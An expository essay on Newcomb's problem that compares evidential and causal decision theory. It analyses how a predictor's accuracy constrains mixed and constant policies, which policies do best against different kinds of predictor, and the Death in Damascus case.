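# Choosing a policy in Newcomb-style problems when the policy is not freely chosen

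## What is Newcomb's problem, and when is a policy not freely chosen?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what will follow from its choice. The physicist William Newcomb devised it around 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor forecast which of these the agent would do, and put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing. The agent knows the rules and that the predictor is almost always right. It does not know what the predictor forecast, and nothing it does now can change what is in the box.

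| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Newcomb's problem is difficult because the reliable forecast ties the contents of the opaque box to the agent's way of choosing. An agent who dependably takes both boxes therefore cannot expect to find the million.

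### Nozick's two arguments

One argument favors taking both boxes. The opaque box already contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. If it contains the million, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If it is empty, two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 in both cases, so decision theorists say it dominates one-boxing.

The rival argument starts from the predictor's record. The predictor has almost certainly foreseen the agent's choice, so an agent who takes both boxes will almost certainly leave with $1,000, and one who takes only one box will almost certainly leave with a million. One-boxing therefore has a much higher expected utility, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

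Nozick compared the arguments again in 1974, as a guest in Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, and drew a separate table for each. The dominance table has one column for a full box and one for an empty box. The other table has one column for a correct forecast and one for a mistaken one. Neither act dominates in that table, because two-boxing pays less if the predictor is right and more if it is wrong. The four outcomes are the same in both tables. Schmidtz and Wright (2008) explain in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* why the choice of columns matters. Dominance reasoning fails when the act affects which column the agent is in. For example, a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether or not she passes has forgotten that studying helps her pass.

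In Newcomb's problem, the act is strong evidence about what is in the box but has no influence on it, and Nozick held that influence is what matters. His example was a man who does not know which of two men is his father. One of the two carried a gene for a fatal disease that strikes in the middle thirties, and anyone who inherits the gene also inherits a tendency towards scholarship. The man would somewhat rather be an academic than a baseball player. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" for him to choose baseball because an academic career would be a sign that he has the gene, since nothing he does now can change who his father is. But Nozick also thought that a clear case does not settle an unclear one until someone explains why the unclear one is less clear, and that one-boxers owed the same explanation for their own favourite parallels.

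One-boxers usually answer that nearly everyone who took one box is rich, and nearly everyone who took two is not. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the two-boxers' standard reply. Suppose there are two buttons, "dark" and "blonde", and pressing the one that matches your hair pays a million to blondes and a thousand to the dark-haired. Almost everyone who presses "blonde" gets rich, but a dark-haired person who presses "dark" has made no mistake, because they could never have won the million. Likewise, the two-boxer faced a box that was already empty. The analogy holds up to a point, but people do change their minds about the boxes after thinking, and thinking can't change their hair colour. The strength of the reply therefore depends on how closely an agent's policy resembles hair colour in this respect.

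Of the first 148 readers of Gardner's column who wrote in with an answer, 89 favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking both; the rest proposed to cheat or rejected the problem. Professional philosophers lean towards taking both. For the latest survey, from 2020, PhilPeople's *Survey Results* reports that 39 per cent of 1,071 respondents favoured both boxes, 31 per cent favoured one and 31 per cent gave other answers.

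### The two theories and their formulas

Each of Nozick's arguments has grown into a theory. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act that would be the best news to learn it had chosen. It values an act A by weighting each outcome with the probability of the relevant state of the world, S, given that the agent does A:

V(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | A) · u(A and Sᵢ)

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences. In the version that the philosopher David Lewis published in 1981, the formula is

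U(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) · u(A and Kᵢ)

Each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does. The probabilities of these hypotheses are not conditional on A, and this is the only difference between the theories here. Other versions of CDT exist. Robert Stalnaker's, for instance, uses the probability that S *would* hold if the agent *were* to do A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* reports that the main versions agree about Newcomb's problem.

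Take CDT first. Only two causal hypotheses matter, that the million is in the box and that it is not. Let q be the agent's probability that it is there. Then

U(one box) = 1,000,000q

U(both boxes) = 1,000,000q + 1,000

The gap is $1,000 whatever q is, so the agent should take both boxes and need not estimate q at all.

EDT needs a figure for the predictor. Call a predictor an action predictor if it forecasts the act itself with a fixed accuracy α, meaning that its forecast matches the act with probability α whichever act the agent takes. For α = 0.99,

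V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = $990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000

The accuracy could be far lower and the verdict would stand. One-boxing has the higher value when

1,000,000α > 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − α)

and hence when 2,000,000α > 1,001,000, or α > 0.5005. A predictor barely better than a coin is enough. The cut-off depends on the ratio of the prizes: with a small prize k and a large prize m it is ½ + k/2m, which comes to 0.55 if the million is only ten times the visible sum. It also assumes, as Nozick pointed out to Gardner's readers, that the agent values money in proportion to its amount.

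Nozick presumed that everybody would take both boxes if the predictor's accuracy were only 0.6. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, thinks he was wrong, and notes that many later writers assume quite modest predictors, often with 90 per cent accuracy. Neal is a two-boxer but wants the problem to be realistic, and he argues that an experimenter with enough money and few scruples could build a modest predictor today from ordinary statistics about people.

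The philosopher Isaac Levi observed in 1975 that knowing a predictor is right 99 per cent of the time does not fix the probabilities that EDT needs. Suppose 99 of every 100 people take both boxes, and the predictor forecasts two-boxing for everyone. It is right 99 per cent of the time, but every one-boxer opens an empty box, so the probability of finding the million given one-boxing is zero. One-boxing has an expected value of $990,000 only if the predictor predicts 99 per cent of one-boxers correctly, which is why the definition of α above applies to each act separately.

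The predictor's accuracy must also hold given everything the agent knows about itself. Neal illustrates this with a game-show story by Viger, Hefer and Viger, in which the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time and asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty. Her probability of finding the million if she one-boxes is then far below 0.99, and EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes. The two theories recommend different choices only for an agent that cannot infer the prediction in advance from what it knows about itself and the predictor's method.

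### Acts and policies

So far the agent has been choosing a single act on one occasion. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation the agent may face. In the standard problem the agent sees the same two boxes whatever the predictor did, so its policy is just the probability p of one-boxing.

A constant policy always takes the same action, whatever the agent observes, so p is either 1 or 0. A mixed policy has p between 0 and 1, as when the agent tosses a coin to decide. A conditional policy makes the action depend on what the agent observes, so it requires something to observe. For example, if both boxes are transparent, an agent might leave the $1,000 behind when it sees the million and take both boxes when it doesn't. Mixed and conditional policies are both varying policies.

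Whether a policy is mixed can depend on what the observer knows. Neal imagines an agent that decides to take one box if the digits of its phone number add up to an even number. Until the agent does the sum, its choice is in effect random from its own perspective. But a predictor that has foreseen this rule and knows the phone number can work out with certainty what the agent will do.

Nozick wanted to keep coin-tossing out, and stipulated that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the agent to choose at random. Neal finds the restriction unmotivated, about as odd as penalising participants whose deliberations involve logarithms. But if agents may randomise, the problem has to say what the predictor responds to. An action predictor responds to the act, including the result of any coin toss. A policy predictor responds to the probabilities in the agent's policy. *Infra-Bayesian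 Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), a study of learning agents, gives a simple model of a policy predictor, which forecasts one-boxing with probability

p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)

At α = 1 the predictor forecasts one-boxing as often as the agent one-boxes. At α = 0.5 it forecasts one-boxing half the time, whatever p is. The formula gives α if the agent always one-boxes and 1 − α if it always two-boxes. An action predictor of the same accuracy would give the same values, so the distinction between the two predictors matters only when the agent randomises. When p = 0.5, for example, a policy predictor with α = 1 forecasts one-boxing half the time. If its draw is independent of the agent's, the forecast matches the act only half the time, whereas an action predictor with α = 1 is always right.

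### Three ways for a policy to be unfree

For the purposes of Newcomb's problem, a policy is not freely chosen when the agent cannot set it independently of the facts the predictor relies on. This can happen for three different reasons, and people discussing the problem often confuse them.

An agent's policy may have causes that the predictor can observe. Nozick suggested picturing the predictor as a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of people's brains before making a forecast. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, draws a causal diagram of the problem. Background traits such as age and education influence which decision theory the agent follows. The traits and the theory together influence both the act and the forecast, which match because they share these causes. The diagram has no arrow in either direction between the act and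 the forecast, because the forecast came first and the agent does not know what it is.

Whether changing a policy helps depends on what the predictor bases its forecasts on. Suppose a reformer could convert a whole population from EDT to CDT. If the predictor uses only age and education, its forecasts don't change, and the converts each collect an extra $1,000. If it uses something the decision theory itself produces (Sjölander mentions eye movements and neural activity), its forecasts shift with the conversion, and the converts mostly lose the million. Sjölander's break-even point is the ratio of the prizes. With the usual sums, conversion pays only if it raises the probability of a two-boxing forecast by less than one in a thousand.

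An agent can still be free when a predictor can read the causes of its decision. Neal's version of the problem requires that participants be free to reconsider and reach a new conclusion, in the ordinary sense of "free", which is compatible with determinism. Other philosophers doubt that an agent whose decision is caused in this way has anything left to decide.

The second way is that the stipulated accuracy may rule a policy out. Suppose the forecast matches this agent's act 99 times in 100, and the predictor cannot foresee how a coin will land. Then the agent does not choose by tossing a fair coin, because no forecast of a fair coin is right more than half the time. This constraint comes from the consistency of the case's description, not from causes, so it holds even if nobody has shaped or measured the agent.

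An agent's policy may have been installed earlier, as a character or a program, so that the agent is already carrying it out when the boxes appear. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) models an agent's disposition as a decision function, a rule that turns a situation into an act, and the forecast depends on which of the possible functions the agent has. People can also partly install a policy in themselves. Several of Gardner's correspondents said that if they heard of the problem before the predictor made its forecast, they would do their best to become one-boxers, and some hoped to change their minds at the last minute and take both boxes. Nozick commented that they gave the predictor too little credit. Causal decision theorists can hold a position described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box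 beforehand but still irrational to one-box when the moment comes.

A policy can be unfree in one of these ways and free in another. A program that always takes both boxes has a fully installed policy. But if it runs in a sealed machine that the predictor has never examined, the predictor can't read the policy's causes and can only guess, and an accuracy of one half rules out no policy. A person's schooling might give the predictor a modest edge, with an accuracy of perhaps 0.6. Her policy then has causes the predictor can read, but she can still rethink it on the spot, and an accuracy that low leaves her room to randomise a good deal.

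In the remaining case, the predictor's accuracy constrains the policy even though the policy has no causes for the predictor to read. Nozick allowed for this when he told Gardner's readers that predictability does not imply determinism. A being that could see ahead in time would be able to forecast an uncaused decision. Determinism does not imply predictability either, because the laws of nature might fix every act even if no procedure could compute the act in advance. The agent's policy would then be fully caused, but the predictor would have no basis for predicting it.

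## Which policies can an agent have if the predictor is reliable?

A predictor's accuracy can rule out some policies even if nobody knows how the predictor works. Wolpert and Benford derive the best-known result of this kind from probability theory alone in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010), later published in *Synthese* as *The lesson of Newcomb's paradox* (2013). They argue that one-boxers and two-boxers have different games in mind, and that nobody can play both at once.

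### The one-boxer's game and the two-boxer's game

Let y be the agent's choice and g the predictor's forecast, each of which is either one-boxing or two-boxing. The probabilities of the four combinations form the joint distribution P(y, g), which can be written in two ways:

P(y, g) = P(g | y) · P(y)

P(y, g) = P(y | g) · P(g)

Both equations are true of any two variables. The disagreement enters when Wolpert and Benford say who controls which factor.

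The one-boxer, called Fearful, uses the first equation. The predictor sets P(g | y), the chance of each forecast given each act, and so sets its own accuracy. The agent sets P(y) by choosing p, the probability of one-boxing, and cannot change the predictor's accuracy. If the predictor is perfect, an agent that sets p = 1 is sure to find the million.

The two-boxer, called Realist, uses the second equation. The predictor moves first and sets P(g), and with it the probability q that the opaque box is full. The agent doesn't know the forecast, so it picks some distribution h(y) and uses it whatever the forecast was, which means P(y | g) = h(y) for both values of g. The agent can't change q, and taking both boxes is worth an extra $1,000 at any q.

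| | One-boxer's game | Two-boxer's game |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sets | the probability of one-boxing | the probability of one-boxing, the same after either forecast |
| Predictor sets | its accuracy for each of the two acts | the probability of forecasting one-boxing |
| Beyond the agent's control | the predictor's accuracy | the chance that the box is full |

A predictor can't have a fixed, high accuracy if the agent can choose with any probability it likes, independently of the forecast. Many people who think about Newcomb's problem want to assume both, and the story seems to allow it, but the assumptions contradict each other under probability theory.

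### Why a fixed accuracy rules out an independent random choice

Suppose the predictor's accuracy is α for each act, as in the definition of an action predictor. The four combinations then have these probabilities:

| | Agent one-boxes | Agent two-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of one-boxing | αp | (1 − α)(1 − p) |
| Forecast of two-boxing | (1 − α)p | α(1 − p) |

In a two-by-two table like this one, the choice is independent of the forecast exactly when the two diagonals have the same product:

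αp · α(1 − p) = (1 − α)p · (1 − α)(1 − p)

If p is strictly between 0 and 1, then p(1 − p) is not zero and we can divide both sides by it. That leaves

α² = (1 − α)²

Neither α nor 1 − α is negative, so α = 1 − α, and α must be ½. If the accuracy is above ½, then, p cannot be strictly between 0 and 1, and the agent must have one of the constant policies, p = 0 or p = 1. The same algebra applies to a predictor that is usually wrong, so the agent can randomise independently of the forecast only when the accuracy is exactly ½.

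Independence is symmetric, so if the agent's choice is independent of the forecast, the predictor must forecast one-boxing equally often when the agent one-boxes and when it two-boxes. But a predictor with α = 0.9 forecasts one-boxing on 90 per cent of the occasions when the agent one-boxes and on 10 per cent of those when it two-boxes. The contradiction disappears only if the agent always one-boxes or always two-boxes, because then only one of these two rates is defined.

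If an agent has p = ½ and the predictor has α = 0.9, the table's diagonal cells are 0.45 and the other two are 0.05. Each forecast occurs half the time. When the predictor forecasts one-boxing and fills the opaque box, the agent one-boxes with probability 0.45/0.50 = 0.9. When it forecasts two-boxing and leaves the box empty, the agent one-boxes with probability 0.05/0.50 = 0.1. Over many occasions the agent one-boxes half the time, as it would by tossing a fair coin, but the result of the toss is correlated with the contents of the opaque box, which the agent never sees.

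The dependence weakens as the policy gets closer to constant. For α = 0.9:

| Probability of one-boxing, p | After a forecast of one-boxing | After a forecast of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| 0.9 | 0.988 | 0.500 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.917 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The predictor also no longer controls q, as it did in the two-boxer's game. Adding up the top row of the joint table gives q = αp + (1 − α)(1 − p). With α = 0.9, the chance that the box is full is 0.1 if the agent always two-boxes, 0.9 if it always one-boxes, and somewhere in between if it mixes the two.

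A longer version of the paper, also titled *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?*, checks whether a hybrid of the two games is possible. It calls a game "over-played" if the players can pick strategies that no joint distribution satisfies. Suppose each player may use its strategies from either game. If the predictor chooses perfect accuracy, the agent's h(y) fixes q, which the predictor was supposed to set, so the game is over-played. If the agent sets P(y) and the predictor sets P(g), with the two independent, the result is the two-boxer's game again. If the agent sets P(y | g) while the predictor sets P(g | y), the proof above applies. For example, an agent that two-boxes with probability ¾ whatever the forecast cannot face a perfect predictor. Wolpert and Benford remark that an agent able to choose that way would have the power to change the predictor's accuracy.

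### How accurate can a predictor be against an agent that randomises?

They offer that remark as a sign that something has gone wrong, and follow it with an exclamation mark. But an agent with a coin that nobody can foresee does have this power. Suppose the agent one-boxes with probability p, the predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability q, and the two draws are independent. The predictor is right if both come out as one-boxing or both as two-boxing:

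P(correct) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − p) + q(2p − 1)

If p is above ½, the predictor's accuracy rises with q, so it does best by always forecasting one-boxing, and it is then right with probability p. If p is below ½, it should always forecast two-boxing, and it is right with probability 1 − p. At p = ½, it is right half the time whatever it forecasts. Accuracy therefore can't exceed the larger of p and 1 − p. Against the agent that two-boxes with probability ¾, the best possible predictor is right 75 per cent of the time. *The operational meaning of min- and max-entropy* (2008) gives the general principle, which it calls a "trivial fact", that the best chance of guessing a random variable without prior information is the probability of its most likely value.

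An overall accuracy of 1 − ε therefore requires an epsilon-deterministic policy. If a predictor is right 99 per cent of the time about an agent whose coin flips it cannot foresee, the agent must take the same action at least 99 per cent of the time.

Many predictors would fall short of the limit. Suppose a predictor simulates the agent once, and the simulated agent makes its own random draw. The predictor then forecasts one-boxing with probability p, so it is right with probability p² + (1 − p)². For p = 0.9 that is 0.82, compared with a limit of 0.9. Neal considers a predictor that runs three such simulations and goes with the majority. It forecasts one-boxing with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or 0.972 when p = 0.9, which gives an accuracy of about 0.88. More simulations would bring the accuracy closer to 0.9 but never above it.

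This limit is compatible with Wolpert and Benford's proof, which allows only p = 0 and p = 1, because the two results measure accuracy differently. The proof assumes that the predictor is equally accurate for each act, while the limit concerns overall accuracy. A predictor that always forecasts one-boxing for an agent with p = 0.99 is right 99 per cent of the time overall, but it is wrong every time the agent two-boxes. In general, when the draws are independent, the chance of a correct forecast is q given one-boxing and 1 − q given two-boxing. These add up to one, so they can't both be above ½. Levi's example of a predictor that forecasts two-boxing for everyone also has unequal accuracy for the two acts, but across a population rather than within one agent's policy.

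A predictor can also be accurate across a population in which nobody has a constant policy. In one of Neal's examples every participant randomises, half of them one-boxing with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell which group a participant belongs to but can't foresee the result of anyone's randomisation, so it forecasts one-boxing for the first group and two-boxing for the second. Four in five of the people who take one box come from the first group, so the predictor is right for 80 per cent of one-boxers and, by the same reasoning, 80 per cent of two-boxers. By the per-act standard this is an action predictor with α = 0.8, even though choices and forecasts are correlated only because the groups differ.

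A participant who knows that her probability of one-boxing is 0.8 can work out that the predictor forecast one-boxing, so she knows the forecast will be right if she takes one box and wrong if she takes both. Neal therefore considers a weaker condition for cases with randomising, namely that nothing a participant knows should change her probability that the forecast is correct, before she conditions on her act. This participant meets it, because her forecast is right with probability 0.8. A track record of 80 per cent would give her a reason to stop randomising only if she had reason to think that the 80 per cent held for each of her own acts, given everything she knows about herself.

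The limit changes if both boxes are transparent, so that the agent can see what the predictor did. Suppose the agent one-boxes with probability a if it sees the million and with probability b if it sees an empty box. If the predictor fills the box with probability q, it is right with probability qa + (1 − q)(1 − b), which is at most the larger of a and 1 − b. Neal repeats an observation by Viger, Hefer and Viger that no forecast can be right about an agent that takes both boxes when the million is there and one box when it isn't (a = 0, b = 1). An agent with the opposite policy makes every forecast right, because it does whatever the predictor expected. Between these extremes, a reliable predictor allows a wider range of policies than it does in the standard problem. If a is close to 1, the predictor can be accurate by always filling the box, and b then doesn't affect its accuracy because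 the agent never sees an empty box.

### Predictors with access to the random draws

The previous section's claims about randomising in the standard problem are based on the assumption that the predictor can't foresee the random draw. A predictor that can foresee it can be arbitrarily accurate, whatever the agent's policy.

A predictor with partial access to an agent's randomizing device can do better than chance without being perfect. For example, an agent might roll a die and one-box on a 1, 2 or 3, so that p = ½. A predictor that knows nothing about the roll is right half the time. If the predictor learns in advance whether the roll will be in the pair 1–2, the pair 3–4 or the pair 5–6, it knows what the agent will do in the first and last cases and has to guess in the middle case. It is then right with probability ⅓ + ⅓ · ½ + ⅓ = 5/6. If it guesses by tossing a fair coin, its accuracy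 is also 5/6 for each act separately, so it is a genuine action predictor facing an agent that varies its choice as much as possible.

The general formula is in *Quantum Information Processing with Finite Resources* (2015), a work on the mathematics of information. Write s for whatever the predictor observes before it makes its forecast. Its best accuracy is

Σₛ P(s) · max P(y | s)

where the maximum is over the agent's two acts. When s carries no information about the draw, this reduces to the larger of p and 1 − p. When s reveals the draw completely, it equals 1.

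An agent with p = ½ can therefore face a predictor with α = 0.9. The predictor only needs some way to predict the coin toss correctly nine times in ten. The agent's choice and the forecast are then correlated because both depend on the coin, although neither influences the other. Realist wrongly inferred that the choice must be statistically independent of the forecast because the agent doesn't know the forecast. Not knowing it only prevents the agent from deliberately acting on it.

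How a predictor could get such access depends on the agent. Neal notes that a predictor that simulates a person's thoughts in detail will have to simulate the room as well, perhaps including any coins the person tosses. He thinks perfect simulation of a human being is impossible even in principle, because quantum mechanics doesn't allow anyone to copy a physical state exactly without disturbing it. A program running on an ordinary computer in an artificial environment is easier to simulate, because a predictor could copy its full state and run the copy on a faster machine to see what it does. If the program takes its random numbers from a deterministic generator, the copy will produce the same numbers, and the forecast will be right whatever p is.

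### Does this resolve the paradox?

Wolpert and Benford think Newcomb's question is "not properly posed" because it doesn't specify which of two games the agent is playing. They argue that specifying the game leaves a single correct answer and removes the conflict between maximising expected utility and dominance, without requiring a theory of free will or causation. A later paper in *Synthese* builds on their work and reaches a similar conclusion. According to its abstract, in ICFO's *New publication in Synthese*, the information missing from the original problem is causal, and supplying it removes the apparent dilemma.

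They also call the stipulation of a perfect predictor a "red herring", since the two games are incompatible at almost any accuracy. They are right about the incompatibility, and it usefully corrects the idea that the puzzle is about infallible beings. But accuracy still matters to the agent, because EDT's recommendation changes at α = 0.5005, and how far an agent can randomise against a predictor that can't see its coin depends directly on how often that predictor is right.

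They also claim that the paradox is the same if the order of events is reversed. Time doesn't appear in their equations, so the "prediction" could come after the choice, and the predictor could even watch the agent choose. Fearful then worries that the predictor will see what he did. Realist has to believe that he can hide his choice so completely that the predictor can only guess, an assumption that looks much less plausible here than in the original story. But if the predictor fills the box after watching the choice, taking both boxes causes the box to be empty, so CDT recommends one-boxing, whereas in the original order it recommends two-boxing. The joint distribution can be identical in the two cases, so it can't contain everything that one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about.

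In a related objection, Neal says that a game in which choice and forecast are independent discards the defining feature of Newcomb's problem, which is that the predictor has some skill. He also denies that two-boxers need such a game. A causal decision theorist can accept that the forecast matches her act with probability 0.9 and still take both boxes, because the formula for U uses her unconditional probability that the box is full, not her probability given the act. This seems correct, so although the proof refutes a two-boxer who says that her choice is statistically independent of a skilled predictor's forecast while she randomises freely, it doesn't refute one who says only that her choice has no influence on the forecast.

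The one-boxer's game also has a difficulty, which Wolpert and Benford acknowledge in a footnote. Read causally, it implies that the agent's choice influences the prediction, but in Newcomb's problem the predictor moves first. Since the two-boxer's game, taken literally, gets the predictor's skill wrong, an agent facing the boxes may reasonably doubt that it is in either game.

Wolpert and Benford say they don't mean to argue for one game over the other, but the agent needs to know which game it is in. A good track record is evidence against the two-boxer's game, provided that the record applies to this agent and the agent's policy isn't constant. It is weaker evidence for the one-boxer's game, in which the agent can move p anywhere between 0 and 1 while α stays the same. The record shows how often forecasts matched the choices people made. Whether they would still match if the agent changed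 its policy depends on how the predictor makes its forecasts, which can't be determined from the joint distribution of past choices and forecasts.

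## Does a constant policy have a higher expected value than a varying one?

Whether a constant policy has a higher expected value depends on how the predictor responds to p, the probability of one-boxing. Constant one-boxing is the best policy against some predictors, but against others an agent can gain a little by sometimes taking both boxes. The agent has nothing to observe in the standard problem, so the only varying policies are mixed ones.

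The agent takes the opaque box whatever it does, so it receives the million whenever the million is there. It receives the visible $1,000 only if it two-boxes, which happens with probability 1 − p. Write M for the million, K for the $1,000 and q(p) for the chance that the box is full when the agent's policy is p. The expected value of the policy is then

V(p) = M · q(p) + K · (1 − p)

This holds whether or not the act and the forecast are correlated, because the total payoff is the sum of the two amounts of money. An agent that raises p by 0.01 gives up $10 of visible money on average, so its expected payoff increases if the chance of a full box rises by more than 0.00001. In general, raising p increases the expected payoff if q rises by more than K/M, or 0.001, per unit of p.

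### Four ways of responding to p

An action predictor of accuracy α fills the box with probability αp + (1 − α)(1 − p). Putting this into the formula and collecting the terms in p gives

V(p) = (1 − α)M + K + p[(2α − 1)M − K]

The expected value is linear in p, so no mixture can beat both constant policies. The bracketed term is positive when α is above the familiar cut-off of 0.5005, and constant one-boxing is then best. Tossing a fair coin is worth $500,500 at any accuracy, halfway between the values of the two constant policies. At the cut-off, every policy is worth that much.

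With the same α, the policy predictor from the study of learning agents fills the box just as often, so every policy has the same expected value.

A proportional predictor fills the box with probability p. Neal credits this version to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The value is

V(p) = pM + (1 − p)K

which rises by $9,990 for every percentage point added to p, so constant one-boxing is again best. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, use the same rule with prizes of 10 and 5. Whatever the agent's policy is, taking both boxes pays 5 more than taking one, yet the value of the policy, 5 + 5p, increases with the probability of taking one. They think this kind of predictor is more realistic for computer programs than one that foresees each act. A program can choose its acts pseudo-randomly, and someone who knows its source code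 may still be able to predict the probabilities it uses.

A threshold predictor fills the box whenever p is above ½ and leaves it empty otherwise. This is the most accurate way to forecast an agent whose coin the predictor can't foresee. Above the threshold,

V(p) = M + (1 − p)K

and the agent does better the more often it takes both boxes, provided that it remains more likely to take one. *Cheating Omega*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, proposes to exploit this with a phone app that performs quantum coin flips. The agent commits itself to flipping twice, taking both boxes if it gets two tails and one box otherwise. Its probability of one-boxing is 0.75, so the predictor fills the box, and the agent expects $1,000,250. A more finely tuned device could bring p closer to ½ and the value closer to $1,000,500. But the agent can't reach that figure, because at p = ½ the box is empty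 and the policy is worth $500.

There is no best policy against a threshold predictor, because an agent can improve on any p above ½ by moving p slightly closer to ½. Bell and colleagues point out that a best policy is guaranteed to exist if the rewards change continuously with the policy, but may not exist if they jump.

A strict predictor fills the box exactly when the probability of one-boxing, p, is at least 1 − δ, for some small δ. The best policy is to two-box as often as this condition allows, with p = 1 − δ, which has an expected value of M + δK. With δ = 0.01, that is $1,000,010.

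Nozick's rule against randomising is the limit of this as δ goes to zero. The box is full only if the agent is certain to one-box, so a mixed policy that one-boxes with probability p is worth (1 − p)K. That is less than the $1,000 from constant two-boxing, so every mixed policy does worse than either constant policy. For example, an agent that one-boxes with probability 0.999 expects $1.

| Predictor | Chance that the box is full | Value of policy p | Best policy | Value of the best policy |
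|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action predictor with α above 0.5005 | αp + (1 − α)(1 − p) | (1 − α)M + K + p[(2α − 1)M − K] | p = 1 | αM |
| Proportional predictor | p | pM + (1 − p)K | p = 1 | $1,000,000 |
| Threshold predictor | 1 if p > ½, otherwise 0 | M + (1 − p)K if p > ½, otherwise (1 − p)K | None; values improve as p falls towards ½ | Always below $1,000,500 |
| Strict predictor | 1 if p ≥ 1 − δ, otherwise 0 | M + (1 − p)K if p ≥ 1 − δ, otherwise (1 − p)K | p = 1 − δ | M + δK |
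| Nozick's rule (δ = 0) | 1 if p = 1, otherwise 0 | M if p = 1, otherwise (1 − p)K | p = 1 | $1,000,000 |

Constant two-boxing isn't the best policy in any row. Choosing between constant one-boxing and a mixture matters much less than avoiding constant two-boxing, because no mixture can be worth as much as $1,001,000 and the mixtures in the table gain less than $500 over $1,000,000.

### How much is the quantum coin worth?

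*Cheating Omega* concludes that something is wrong with any decision theory that just one-boxes without using quantum dice. This is correct against a threshold predictor, but the gain depends on the predictor being bad at predicting this agent. If the predictor can't foresee the dice roll but is still right 99 per cent of the time, the agent can two-box only once in a hundred times, for an expected gain of at most $10. One reader of the post objected that the predictions were no longer as good as the problem stipulates.

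The strategy also fails if the predictor has access to the coins. Another reader imagined a predictor that entangles the contents of the box with the coins, so that the box holds the million only if at least one coin lands heads. The two-flip agent then finds the box empty exactly when it takes both boxes, and its expected value falls to $750,250.

The post also considers a threshold predictor that makes random errors. If it reverses its forecast one time in a hundred, constant one-boxing is worth $990,000 and the two-flip strategy $990,250, so the $250 gain remains. The advantage of quantum dice disappears if the predictor is poor enough, though the post claims otherwise because of an arithmetic error. Against a predictor that tosses a coin, it values constant two-boxing at $500,500, but the correct figure is $501,000, which is $1,000 more than one-boxing and more than any mixture. If the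 predictor follows its threshold rule with probability β and reverses it otherwise, the value of mixtures that one-box with probability just above ½ approaches βM + K/2, while constant two-boxing is worth (1 − β)M + K. Two-boxing is therefore better when β is below 0.50025.

Real predictors may not have a sharp threshold. Bell and colleagues note that even someone with a program's source code may be unable to extract its exact probabilities, but can always estimate them by running the program repeatedly. A predictor that works from such samples responds smoothly to p.

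Neal's predictor that simulates the agent three times and goes with the majority is an example. It fills the box with probability 3p² − 2p³, and the agent does best where the slope of this curve equals K/M:

6p(1 − p) = 0.001

The larger solution is p = 0.999833, which yields eight cents more than constant one-boxing. With one simulation, the predictor is proportional, so mixing gains nothing. With five, the same method shows that the best mixture gains a little under $4. As the number of simulations grows, the curve approaches a step at ½ and the possible gain approaches $500.

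Neal also asks whether the agent would still want to randomise once it is deliberating. He assumes that the simulations are conscious, so a participant can't tell whether it is the real one or one of the three copies, and gives each possibility a probability of ¼. If it is real, one-boxing costs $1,000. If it is a copy, its choice matters only when the other two copies disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p), and one-boxing then secures the million. The expected loss and gain balance when

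¼ · K = ¾ · 2p(1 − p) · M

This is the same equation as before, so the participant has no reason to depart from the p that an outside observer would recommend. Eight cents is trivial, but Neal uses the result to reject the idea that an agent and its simulations should count as one person who must make one choice.

### Death in Damascus

Being predictable helps an agent in Newcomb's problem but hurts it in Death in Damascus, a decision problem that Allan Gibbard and William Harper based on an old story. Death will come for you tomorrow, and you can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has already predicted which city you will be in and will go there, so you survive only if the prediction is wrong.

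Bell and colleagues give survival a value of 10 and let Death choose each city with the probability that your policy gives it. Let p now be the probability of staying in Damascus. You survive if you stay and Death goes to Aleppo, which has probability p(1 − p), or if you flee and Death goes to Damascus, which has the same probability. The value of the policy is

V(p) = 10p(1 − p) + 10(1 − p)p = 20p(1 − p)

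Both constant policies are worth zero, the lowest possible value, and every mixture is worth more. The best policy is to toss a fair coin, which is worth 5. If Death instead always went to the city the agent was more likely to choose, the value would be 10 times the smaller of p and 1 − p, and the fair coin would still be best, with the same value of 5.

The coin doesn't help if Death predicts the act itself. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which proposes an alternative to CDT and EDT, uses a version in which Death will be in Aleppo if you decide to flee and in Damascus if you decide to stay. Fleeing costs $1,000. You die either way, so you should stay and save the $1,000. If the journey is free and an action predictor has accuracy α for each act, you survive with probability 1 − α whatever p is, so every policy is worth 10(1 − α).

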